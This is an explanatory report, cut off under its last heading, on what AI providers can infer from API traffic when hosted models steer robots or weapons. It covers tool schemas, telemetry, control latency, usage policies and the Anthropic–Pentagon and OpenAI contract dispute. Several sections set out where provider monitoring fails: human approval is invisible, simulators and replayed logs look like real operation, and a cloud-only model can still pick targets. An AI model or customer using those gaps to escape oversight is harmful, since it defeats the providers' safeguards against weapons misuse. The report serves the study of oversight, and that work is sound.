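# What API Traffic Can Reveal About AI Models Controlling Robots and Weapons

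## What does a provider receive when a machine uses its model?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large AI models and sell access to them over the internet. A developer's software sends a request (text, and sometimes images or sound) to a data centre through an application programming interface (API), and the model's answer comes back, often within seconds. A model that runs on its maker's servers or a cloud company's, instead of being installed by the developer, is called a hosted model. Much of what developers build this way only displays output on a screen, but an answer can also be a command to a set of wheels, a laboratory robot or a drone. When it is, part of the machine's decision-making takes place in text on the servers of a company that has never seen the machine.

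That company is the provider. The customer is the developer or firm that holds the API account and builds a product on the model. The end user is the person who uses the product, often without knowing which model it runs on. A cloud company or reseller may stand between provider and customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who submits inputs to its model, Claude, including customers who arrive through a cloud company and the end users of other firms' products.

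The customer can see nearly everything, including the prompts, the code, the machine's own logs and the place where it runs. The end user sees the machine move, while the provider sees requests, answers and an account. An intermediary may see the same requests, and may leave the provider knowing less about who sent them. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can steer robots, and used OpenAI's and Google's models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. OpenAI's servers were thus producing robot commands for a study that Anthropic published.

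### A rover and its messages

As a hypothetical example, a small four-wheeled rover checks on plants in a greenhouse. It has a camera, a cheap onboard computer and a wireless connection.

The onboard software first sends a system prompt, which contains the customer's standing instructions to the model to steer the rover, go slowly and stop if a person comes within a metre. It also sends a tool schema for each function the model may call. A tool schema is the customer's description of a function, with its name, purpose and parameters. The rover's `drive` function takes a speed in metres per second, a turn in degrees and a duration in seconds. Its only other function, `photo`, takes no parameters and returns a picture from the front camera. The provider receives these descriptions but not the code that runs the functions, which is stored on the rover. The gardener, who is the end user, then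 types an instruction to see whether the tap at the end of row four is dripping, and the software adds it to the request.

The model can move the rover only by writing a tool call, which is a request that the customer's software run a function, such as `drive` with speed 0.3, turn 0 and seconds 10. The provider has this call because its servers generated it. The call then goes to the rover, where the onboard software may check it and cap the speed. A motor controller adjusts the current to each wheel many times a second, based on readings from the wheel sensors. The provider sees none of what happens on the rover unless the customer chooses to send it.

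Ten seconds later the software sends a tool result, which reports the outcome of the call: status "ok", distance 2.9 metres. The model then calls `photo`. The picture does not yet show the tap, so the model calls `drive` again. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the same loop for AI agents in general: plan, act, observe the result, adjust, repeat. The software commonly resends the whole conversation with every request, so a late request can contain the system prompt, the schema and all the earlier calls and results. Berman and colleagues kept every earlier camera frame in the conversation this way, adding one new frame each turn.

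The customer's software wrote "ok, 2.9 metres", and the provider cannot tell from this text alone whether the rover moved that far. The figure may come from wheel sensors, which would also count wheels spinning on a wet floor as distance. The "ok" may mean only that the motor controller accepted the command. A programmer testing the software at a desk, with no rover attached, might have the function return 2.9 every time.

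Real machines divide the work at about the same place, partly because hosted models answer too slowly to control motors directly. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) explains that a drone's flight controller is low-level firmware that sends commands straight to the motors and keeps the craft level without pilot input. In one set of simulated tests by Berman and colleagues, the language model sent a robot dog only its forward, sideways and turning speeds, and a separate neural network turned those into leg movements. The language model's provider would have received a record of the speeds but no information about the legs.

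The model's own commentary is also not enough to establish what happened. The same researchers let Claude Opus 4.6 steer a physical robot dog around an office, with a crosshair drawn on the camera image as an aid. The model recognised a small trash can ahead, but said it was to the left of the crosshair and judged the way safe. The can was directly in front of the dog, which caught a leg in it and dragged it a couple of metres before the researchers stopped the run. Someone who read only the model's text up to the collision would have concluded that the path was clear.

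So the provider has to reason from a handful of materials, none of them the machine itself:

- Content is the words, code and data in the requests and answers, including tool calls and tool results.
- Tool descriptions are the schemas, with whatever their names, units and limits disclose.
- Audio and images are the recordings or live streams that a machine or its user sends to the model.
- Timing is when requests arrive, how far apart, and for how long.
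- Account metadata is information about the sender and the connection, as distinct from the message.

The last item can be fairly detailed. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which govern developers' use of its Gemini models, list billing history, authentication details, the length of each prompt and response, and possibly device identifiers and IP addresses. An IP address may belong to a rented server rather than to the machine being controlled. How long providers keep the content also varies. Google logs paying customers' prompts and responses for a limited period, and under some contracts, known as zero data retention, a provider does not store them after answering.

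### Engineering use and live control

Engineering use means using a model to design, code or test a physical system, which can happen long before the system operates. Live control means using a model's outputs to direct the system while it operates, as in the greenhouse.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is an example of engineering use. The company split eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams and asked them to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude succeeded in about half the time it took the team without it. In Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, run with the evaluation company Andon Labs, the models did the programming themselves. They had to make a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. This meant writing software that built a map from video, located the drone on it, planned a route, picked the person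 out from a reference photo and kept them in view. Traffic from work like this looks like programming.

The model controlled the robot dog in the office live, sending each command during the walk. Anthropic's 2026 preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification that lets AI agents operate laboratory and factory equipment, describes another example of live control. An agent at the University of Washington supervised a machine for copying DNA, watched the measurements as the copying proceeded, and stopped the procedure at the right moment.

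A single job can shift from live control to engineering use. While testing the standard, Anthropic saw Claude control a laser live, adjusting it, checking through a camera where the beam had gone, and adjusting it again. Claude then wrote a script that aligned the laser in a single command, without the model reasoning at each step. After that, the laser could move without any new request to the provider. The provider would have received the script but no sign of how often anyone ran it.

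Engineering use and live control need separate names because they produce different traffic. Engineering use can leave long, detailed traffic that stops before the machine first runs. Live control produces traffic during the operation, but that traffic may contain little more than speeds and pictures. Most published evidence about weapons work concerns engineering use, and a provider's success in finding it is weak evidence that the same provider would notice a weapon under live control.

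### What the usage policies forbid

Until November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), it then replaced this requirement with automated and manual monitoring. Without registration, a provider has to infer much of what a customer is building from API traffic.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules cover both making and using weapons. Anthropic prohibits customers from using Claude to "develop or operate software or components for the testing or operation of weapons", and names targeting and fire control. It separately prohibits fitting weapons to drones, vehicles or other unmanned platforms. OpenAI bans "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars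 content that facilitates violence, terrorism or illegal activity. This would cover many weapons projects, but the policy does not name weapons and leaves more to interpretation.

Anthropic may tailor its restrictions by contract for certain government customers, and OpenAI may approve particular partners for national-security work case by case. A provider could therefore correctly identify a military system and still need to check the contract before calling its use of the model a violation.

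Other rules cover machines that could hurt someone by accident. OpenAI prohibits "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and its definition includes steps that materially affect a person's safety. Google's robotics models are those that can control robotic hardware, and developers must agree "to not use the Robotics Models for safety-critical applications or work", such as healthcare and transportation.

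Anthropic's requirements are the most detailed. They apply when a model's outputs are "acted upon by hardware without human approval" and the hardware can, for example, move through a space where people may be present, strike or crush someone, release hazardous energy, or act on a human body. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if the connection to Anthropic fails. Limits such as those on speed and force must come from the equipment or from a controller that does not depend on the model. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presented these controls as an addition, effective 12 November 2026. The revision also drew on weapons misuse the company had observed over the past year.

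Providers begin enforcing their policies by examining the traffic they receive. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, automated systems that flag requests as likely violations during a conversation. For some risks, the company also summarizes individual interactions and examines the summaries together, because some misuse is visible only across many interactions. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes using both automated systems and human review.

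### From text to motion

These rules are hard to apply to the rover's messages. The provider has text about an action and must judge whether a physical action follows, who is supervising it, and what it is for.

Sometimes a model's commands go to a simulator and no machine moves. Berman and colleagues asked models to walk a robot dog to a table marked with a large blue X, both in a simulator and with a physical robot. A physical robot can hurt people nearby. In one physical run, a model mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table and sent the robot at the door until someone stopped it. Yet a command to walk forward can be identical in both settings. The customer can choose between them in a line of code that the provider has no need to receive. Strands Agents, which publishes software for connecting AI agents to robots, gives an example in which the developer sets `mode="real"`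 when creating the robot in code.

Human supervision is hard to see for a similar reason. Anthropic exempts commands from its physical-action requirements if a qualified person reviews them before the equipment executes them. If the greenhouse software shows each `drive` call to a qualified operator and waits for approval, the requirements no longer apply. The approval happens on the customer's side, so the provider receives the same tool call as it would without the review. A customer can mention the approval step in the system prompt, but the provider has no other evidence of it.

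The provider still has to work out the machine's purpose, which determines whether the weapons bans apply. Anthropic chose the find-and-follow task for its drone tests because the same ability can serve search and rescue or abusive surveillance. Driving is even more ambiguous. A `drive` function with a speed, a turn and a duration would suit either the greenhouse rover or a vehicle of the same size carrying explosives. To tell them apart, the provider needs other evidence in the traffic: a revealing tool name, a picture, a conversation about the payload, or an earlier session in which the customer asked for help building the vehicle.

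## Which robots and weapons depend on a hosted model at all?

The greenhouse rover can wait for a data centre to respond because it moves at 0.3 metres per second and can stand still between instructions, but a drone in a gusty wind cannot wait. Other machines could wait but have no need to, because their models run on board or their software uses no large AI model. A provider can draw inferences only from the traffic it receives, so the most it could detect depends on which parts of a machine's control a distant model can handle.

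### The layers of a robot's control

Engineers usually split a robot's control into layers by how quickly each must react. The reaction times below are typical, but the boundaries between layers vary from machine to machine.

| Layer | What it settles | Usual pace | Can a hosted model serve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilisation | How much power each motor gets, so that the machine stays upright or level | Hundreds of times a second or more | No |
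| Motion planning | The path of an arm, a wheel or an aircraft over the next moments | A few to some tens of times a second | Sometimes, with help from software on the machine |
| Task planning | What to do next, such as which object to pick up | Every few seconds or minutes | Yes |
| Command | What the job is, in speech or writing | Once per job | Yes |

When someone types an instruction for a delivery drone to take a box to the north gate, the task planner turns it into steps: take off, fly to the gate, check that the ground is clear, descend. The motion planner finds a route around a tree. The flight controller compares the tilt its sensors measure with the tilt the route requires, and adjusts the motors. Each layer sets a target for the layer below, which works toward it without waiting for further instructions, so a slow planner doesn't slow down a fast controller.

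### What a half-second reply costs

A machine that repeatedly senses, computes and acts is running a control loop. At 100 Hz, or 100 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 10 milliseconds. If a hosted model takes 500 milliseconds to reply, including the trip in both directions, the loop runs 50 cycles before the reply arrives. In that time, a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres, so any correction for a gust arrives 7.5 metres past the point where the gust hit. A rover moving at 0.3 metres per second would travel 15 centimetres in the same time.

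For a machine that has to balance, small errors also grow while it waits for the model's answer. A metre-long rod stood on its end and released at a 5-degree tilt leans about 17 degrees after half a second. A two-legged robot faces a similar problem, and better judgement from the model doesn't help if the answer arrives after the robot has fallen.

A model can keep a robot moving between replies by returning a block of future movements, which the robot carries out while the next request is under way. If a reply takes 500 milliseconds and the robot makes 50 movements a second, each block needs at least 25 movements. The robot then acts on old information for half a second at a time, which is tolerable for an arm folding a towel on a table but much less so for an aircraft flying among trees. Sending requests more often does not solve this. The software could send one every 10 milliseconds without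 waiting for the previous answer and receive 100 answers a second, but each would still be based on data half a second old.

### Cloud-served and on-board robot models

Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The larger part of the model runs in the cloud and responds in under 160 milliseconds. A smaller part on the robot converts those responses into movements and compensates for some of the delay. Going from an observation to a block of movements takes about 250 milliseconds. The robot still receives 50 movement commands a second, or 12 to 13 in the time each block takes to produce. A hosted model can therefore be used for motion planning, at least for robot arms at a bench, if its maker designs it for speed and puts part of it on the robot.

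In September 2025, Google's next generation, Gemini Robotics 1.5, split the work between two models. The planner reasons about the scene, plans the steps and sends each one in ordinary language to the action model, which moves the robot. Google offered the planner to developers through its API but limited the action model to selected partners, so ordinary API customers were buying only the task-planning layer. Berman and colleagues divided control of their robot dog in a similar way.

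Other designs keep everything on the machine. In June 2025 Google released Gemini Robotics On-Device, a version that runs on the robot and needs no data network. In February 2025 the robot maker Figure announced Helix, the control system for its humanoid robots. A model with 7 billion parameters processes the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second, and a much smaller network controls the joints 200 times a second. Both run on processors inside the robot, so even the larger model, whose role a hosted model could most easily have filled, sends no data out.

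A model can also run on a nearby computer, rather than on the robot or in a distant data center. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, measured a response time of 73 milliseconds for its π0 model on a computer attached to the robot and 86 milliseconds when the robot reached the computer over Wi-Fi. The network added only 13 milliseconds, so a server in the next room can be nearly as fast as one on the robot.

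### Machines that send their maker nothing

Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as π0, whose parameters Physical Intelligence released in 2025. The model can then run in a workshop or a vehicle without sending requests to its maker. If a customer runs it on a rented server, the traffic goes to the company that rents out the server. A maker that licenses an on-board model without publishing it usually cannot observe the model in operation either, although it knows from the licence who the customer is.

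API traffic is most likely to mislead when a customer uses a hosted model to write code and then runs the code without the model, as with the script that aligned Anthropic's laser. A customer could have a hosted model write a drone's tracking software and then fly the drone with the network switched off, so the provider would have a record of only the engineering. The laboratories' threat reports include a drone swarm with a language model on board. The provider would see no live traffic from that swarm, both because its language model runs on board and because code written with a hosted model can run without it.

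Many weapons need no hosted model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun from the 1980s that defends ships against missiles and can fire fully autonomously. The gun uses no language model, and a missile closing at several hundred metres a second leaves no time to query one in a data centre. A provider that finds no weapons under live control in its traffic has therefore learned very little about how many autonomous weapons exist.

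### OpenAI's argument that the cloud excludes autonomous weapons

In February 2026, where a model runs became part of a public dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Department wanted AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that these included weapons development and battlefield operations. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department covering classified networks.

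In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, the company lists three red lines. One is that nobody may use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". (The others concern mass domestic surveillance and high-stakes automated decisions.) Its case that the line will hold has three premises:

- The deployment is cloud-only. OpenAI does not put its models on edge devices, meaning computers on or near the machine that the model serves.
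- Fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment.
- OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers on the deployment, and these let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines.

If the deployment is cloud-only and the weapons need models deployed at the edge, the weapons cannot run on it, whatever the Department intends. The classifiers, the contract and OpenAI staff with security clearances are a second line of defence. In its own Q&A, OpenAI addressed whether the Department could power autonomous weapons with its models and said it was "confident that this cannot happen".

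The contract wording is narrower than the red line. The Department "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also may not make other high-stakes decisions that those same rules require a human to approve. The contract cites Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023, under which any use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must first undergo "rigorous verification, validation, and testing".

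The word "independently" leaves room for a model that proposes targets to an officer who approves them. The ban also applies only where other rules require human control. Directive 3000.09 does not forbid autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain systems. If a weapon passes that review and no other rule requires human control, the ban does not appear to stop OpenAI's model from directing it.

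In response to the worry that the Department might loosen its rules, OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. In the published wording, though, the date applies to the directive cited in the sentence on testing. The sentence that limits autonomous weapons mentions law, regulation and policy without a date, although a court might still read it OpenAI's way. On 2 March the company announced added language that tightened the limits on surveillance of Americans, and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. It announced no change to the weapons sentence.

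### Whether cloud and edge are separate places

Anthropic had apparently considered the same arrangement and turned it down. The Atlantic reported this, citing a source familiar with the negotiations, and Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, relayed the account in some detail. Under the proposal, Anthropic's models would stay in the cloud and out of the weapons. They would synthesise intelligence before an operation and make no decisions to kill. Anthropic reasoned that in modern military systems the boundary between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient". Battlefield networks can link drones to one another and to data centres. The drones have to survive without a connection, but a military will want to keep them connected to the most capable models for as long as it can.

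The Pentagon is also working to push computing resources closer to the battlefield through its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, according to The Decoder's summary of the report. In a January speech that Tech Policy Press reproduced, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised AI "from the back offices of the Pentagon to the tactical edge". If it could run the model, a server in a vehicle a few kilometres behind the front could be classed as part of a cloud and still answer almost as fast as a computer on the drone. Physical Intelligence's 13 milliseconds of Wi-Fi delay give an idea of how small the difference can be.

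A second-hand report from one anonymous source is weak evidence of what Anthropic thought, and it is not evidence that the Department has connected a weapon to any hosted model. But the argument does not depend on the source and can be tested using the layers of control alone.

A hosted model is too far away to run the stabilisation layer, which keeps a quadcopter level or steers a missile through its last second of flight. Hosted models are also a poor fit for weapons that must work while an enemy is jamming their radio links, and this is the best practical support for OpenAI's premise. An army that expects jamming will want target selection to run on board. By refusing edge deployment, OpenAI keeps its models out of onboard targeting systems and avoids handing over copies that its classifiers could not monitor.

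A hosted model can still choose the target from a distance. A drone could circle for twenty minutes, sending a photograph to a data centre every ten seconds. A hosted model would compare each photograph with a description of the vehicles to attack and, if it found a match, return a tool call identifying the vehicle. If the reply took three seconds, a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second would travel 30 metres in the meantime, but simple tracking software on the drone would keep it in view, and the autopilot would carry out the attack. No person would have approved the attack, even though the deployment is cloud-only and the model takes no part in the fast loop.

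Directive 3000.09 would treat this as an autonomous weapon. It defines one as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and the definition doesn't depend on where the computing happens. OpenAI's premise therefore holds only for weapons that do all their decision-making on board. The cloud-only rule excludes that design, which may be the one a military would most want. For other designs, OpenAI has to rely on its contract, its classifiers and its staff.

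### The Pentagon's position and the critics

The Department objected to any company having a say at all. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuit that Anthropic later brought, describes the meeting. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, declared to the court that Anthropic had wanted the Department to phone it in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

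A senior official made a more practical complaint, reported by Axios and repeated in Scientific American, that the restrictions left considerable grey area and that negotiating individual uses with a supplier was unworkable. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, offered Scientific American two interpretations. The generous one is that the line is hard to draw, at least for surveillance. The other is that officials want the forbidden uses and would rather not say so. The example of the drone that circles and sends photographs gives the generous interpretation some support, because the same software can find a vehicle for an analyst or an autopilot.

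Anthropic's argument to the Department was mostly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. That objection applies wherever the model runs.

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman described his company's principle as "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Responsibility is a weaker requirement than approval, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets, just as for a minefield.

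Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, told The Intercept (2026) that OpenAI might consider its red lines "fake" and have written the contract to provide cover. Or it might understand the contract differently from the Department, which he thought was also bad. A commentator at the University of Oxford said outsiders could not judge the scope of the safeguards while the contract was unpublished.

In September, Biddle (2026) reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* on more than 400 pages of documents about the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Intercept had obtained them by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. One contract reflects OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. Many of the pages are heavily redacted.

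*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a version of OpenAI's contract asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was the Department's draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. If the clause were in force, it would weaken the safeguard provided by the model's own refusals, but it would not necessarily affect what OpenAI's classifiers can monitor.

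### What a provider can see on a classified network

The best public evidence on visibility comes from Anthropic's lawsuits. Hegseth had designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems. The Department did so partly because it feared that Anthropic could disable a deployed model or alter its behaviour during an operation. To answer this, Anthropic had to explain how little access it has.

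The Department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, since March 2025. It reached them through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces Anthropic's early lead at the Pentagon in part to Amazon, which had spent years building a cloud for classified data. In its order of 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out what Anthropic could and could not do once a model was in place:

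- It could not view the Department's prompts, and had no direct view of how the Department used the model.
- A monitoring safeguard gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the safeguard could not intervene.
- Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. An update meant training a new model to replace the old one, and the Department and the cloud companies tested each new model before approving it.
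- The ban on lethal autonomous warfare was purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

Anthropic's classifiers can flag requests to the commercial version of Claude, but Anthropic received neither the government customer's traffic nor the scores that software assigned to it. A model's maker may be unable to see its traffic if someone else controls the data centre where it runs. The term "cloud-only" therefore describes where a model runs, and any claim that the provider can monitor it needs separate evidence.

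Anthropic heard about at least one operation through conversation with a contractor, though its own systems could not have revealed it. Michael told the court that an Anthropic executive had asked one of the Department's software suppliers about Claude's use in an operation. The record does not show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

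On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the risk, upholding a parallel designation under another statute by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This does not contradict the California findings about access, because a company can shape a model before delivery and still be unable to see how it is used afterwards. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the litigation was continuing in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

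OpenAI says its arrangement gives it more than usage policies to rely on. When announcing it, OpenAI criticised other laboratories for using such policies as their main safeguard in national-security work, and the California findings support that criticism in the case of Claude Gov. OpenAI says it keeps control of its "safety stack", the classifiers and other protections around the model, and that security-cleared engineers work with the government and security-cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". It could end the contract if the Department broke the terms.

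The public does not know how much OpenAI sees in practice. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement whether prompts or classifier results ever leave the classified network, how many cleared employees can read them, or how often the classifiers are wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department to deploy its AI models* noted that OpenAI was not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses, at the time of the deal. One hint is the "information sharing" provision in all four companies' 2025 agreements, which Biddle describes as a two-way exchange of data. The provision could cover test results and technical problems without covering any operational prompts.

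Even full access to the prompts would not show whether a human is in the loop, because any human approval happens on the customer's side, as with the greenhouse rover. In a memo to his staff that leaked in March, Amodei guessed that safeguards like OpenAI's were, for military uses, "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". Those percentages are rhetoric. He was writing about a competitor within hours of losing the government's business, and Fortune (2026) reported that he apologized after the leak. But his technical argument, as The Decoder reported it, was that a model cannot determine whether a human is in the loop. That argument is sound, and it also applies to a classifier reading the same text.

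OpenAI's cleared staff can learn more than its classifiers about how a model is used, because an engineer who works beside the users can look at the software around the model and ask what happens to its output. But the people best placed to notice a breach may also be helping to build the system. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies the military use of AI, told Biddle that the companies' engineers were "working in lockstep" with the Department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing.

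The Department has widened its choice of suppliers. It has announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put AI on its classified networks for lawful operational use. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Department also approved a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work at the end of August. OpenAI's published account of its red lines and classifiers covers only the classified deployment, and the other suppliers may not have the same visibility into how their models are used, or any at all.

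## What do tool descriptions and tool results give away?

A provider receives through its ordinary public API the kind of text that Anthropic could not see in the Pentagon's deployment. When a customer's software controls a machine, the tool schemas and tool results are usually the most useful parts of that text.

### What a schema contains

Many developers connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in November 2024. *DADL* (2026), a proposal for a new way of describing tools, explains that the customer's software asks a tool server for its list of tools and gets back each tool's name, description and parameters. The standard sets the format of this exchange, but whoever wrote the server decides the contents. The exchange is convenient for manufacturers because, as *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025) points out, a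 model can look up the functions of a robotic cell (a workstation with a robot in it) when it needs them, without being trained on that cell. With a hosted model, the tool descriptions pass through the provider's servers.

Function names are the easiest part to interpret. *AgentRob* (2026) describes software that lets AI agents operate two Unitree robots, the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid G1. The Go2's functions include `act_move`, `act_hello`, `act_heart`, `act_backflip` and `get_front_image`. A backflip function implies a robot that can move its whole body, and a front camera implies that the body has a front. The G1 has the same camera functions, but its only action functions are `act_move` and `act_hello`, so a provider that received its list could infer much less.

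Units give further clues about what a tool controls. A parameter called `speed` could belong to a video player, but a speed in metres per second describes something travelling through space, and a torque in newton-metres describes something with a motor. Coordinate frames, the origins and axes used to define positions, can be more specific. Robot developers conventionally use `base_link` for a frame fixed to the robot's body and `map` for one fixed to its surroundings. They also point the z axis upwards, while the game engine Unity points y upwards. A description such as "z: height above the table" is therefore evidence of robotics, but only slight evidence, because other game engines also point z upwards.

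A speed limit or an `emergency_stop` function suggests that the developer was worried about hitting something. The absence of either is much harder to interpret. Anthropic's rules require speed and force limits that don't depend on the model, so a careful customer may keep them out of the schema. *Amazing ROS 2 MCP*, which announces a connector between AI agents and robots, lists "velocity clamping" among its safety controls, meaning the connector can reduce an excessive speed to a maximum after the model has sent its command. A factory arm with a hard-wired stop button might also have no visible safety functions. Even an `emergency_stop` function can mislead, because a student working with a simulated arm might have copied it from a tutorial.

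The most widely shared schemas are among the least specific. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is common open-source software for building robots, in which programs exchange messages over named channels called topics. Glama's *ROS MCP Server* page lists 17 functions of a connector between ROS and language models. Most have names like `get_topics`, `publish_once` and `call_service`, which would suit many kinds of software. The descriptions are more revealing. One example sends a forward speed of 1.0 (one metre per second) to `/cmd_vel`, the usual topic for velocity commands. The `ping_robot` function checks whether a robot's network address responds.

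A provider can tell from these descriptions that the customer has connected a model to ROS, but not what the model controls. PyPI's *ROS MCP Server* page, where developers download the connector, shows it controlling a production industrial robot, a home robot that fetches a Coke from the fridge, and a virtual Go2 in NVIDIA's simulator. The provider could receive the same descriptions in all three cases.

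### Why tool results usually reveal more

A model using the ROS connector can begin by calling `get_topics`, which returns a list from the robot's own software. The list might include `/battery_state`, `/joint_states`, `/gripper/force` and `/scan`, the usual name for readings from a laser range-finder. Such a list would reveal more about the machine than all 17 tool descriptions.

The developer writes a schema once and decides what it contains, but results come from a running system, perhaps thousands of times a day, and include details that nobody thought to remove. Many of these details are telemetry, the measurements a machine reports about itself. For instance, a small rover's battery might dip from 12.6 volts to 11.9 when its motors start, because a heavy current pulls the voltage down, and recover to 12.5 when they stop. A simple simulator would more likely report 12 volts throughout.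 A real range-finder pointed at a wall might return 1.502, 1.497 and 1.504 metres, where a simple simulated one returns 1.5 three times.

Hardware faults are even better evidence of real hardware, since few developers simulate problems like a loose cable. In PyPI's industrial example, Claude had the technicians' manuals and a single instruction to test the robot's gripper. It worked out the robot's custom message types, ran its own tests, found an anomaly and reported the cause. A provider serving such a session could receive the text of the manuals, probably with the robot's make and model, and readings that differ from the manuals' specifications. If everything had worked, the session might have produced little more than a series of "ok" messages.

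Tool results can also suggest that a robot is simulated. Archestra, a catalogue of MCP tools, lists another ROS connector, whose demonstration has a model open the robot simulator Gazebo and call a service that resets the simulated world. A physical room can't be reset this way, so if the call succeeds, the session almost certainly involves a simulator. The developer may still use the same schema with a physical robot at another time.

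Some interfaces hide identifying details for ordinary engineering reasons. *Robot Context Protocol (RCP)* (2025) proposes one that returns live sensor data, faults and notices of completed behaviours, but hides control loops and device-specific configuration. This makes it easier to write software that works with different robots, but also gives the provider less information for identifying a particular robot.

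### The same function on an arm, in a simulator and in a game

Suppose a customer's schema contains one function, `move_object`, with the description "Move an object to a position". It takes an object's name and three numbers, x, y and z. The model calls it for `crate_3` with x = 0.42, y = -0.15 and z = 0.30.

On a factory arm, the numbers in the call could be distances in metres from the arm's base. The customer's software converts them into joint angles, and the arm picks up the crate and sets it down there. A simulator can run the same software and update the position of a crate that exists only in its memory. A video game can skip the arm and move the crate by overwriting its three coordinates. The provider receives the same schema and generates the same call in all three cases. Adding "in metres" to the schema would barely help the provider tell these cases apart, because simulators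 and many games use metres too.

The results might differ:

| Tool result | Why it favours a real arm | How else it could arise |
|---|---|---|
| "ok" | It doesn't | On an arm, in a simulator or in a game |
| Final position 0.4187, -0.1523, 0.3009 | Real motors stop slightly off target | The simulator adds random error |
| "Grip lost, force 0.4 N" | Real objects slip | The simulator models friction |
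| "Joint 4 at 71 °C, reducing speed" | Few simulators model a hot motor | The developer is replaying an old log |
| "Stop button pressed" | It implies a button and a person | The developer scripted it as a test |

A tool result that includes a physics time step would suggest a simulator, and one that includes a score, such as ten points for a crate, would suggest a game.

A clue's strength depends on how much more often it appears with one kind of system than with another. In an invented example, a lost-grip message appears in 20 of every 100 sessions with a real arm and 1 of every 100 with a simulator. Receiving that message multiplies the odds of a real arm versus a simulator by 20. If those odds started at 1 to 50, they rise to 20 to 50, so a simulator is still more likely.

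A motor-temperature warning in the same session would again raise the odds that the robot is real, but by less than it would on its own. Someone who simulates a slipping crate has probably simulated some other problems too, so a provider that treated the two messages as independent would be overconfident.

Replayed logs are particularly hard to tell from live operation because every reading in them is real. A developer can record an arm's messages and feed them to the model days later while fixing a bug. The provider would receive real sensor noise and real faults, although nothing is moving. The dry-run mode in *Amazing ROS 2 MCP*, which processes a command without carrying it out, creates a similar difficulty because a developer could use it with a powered-up robot whose sensors are still sending readings.

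Checking commands against later readings would catch some of these cases. If the model orders a rover half a metre forward, the measured distance to the wall ahead should shrink by about that much, but in a dry run it would not. This works less well against simulators, because a good simulator also produces readings that match the commands.

### Whose word the provider is taking

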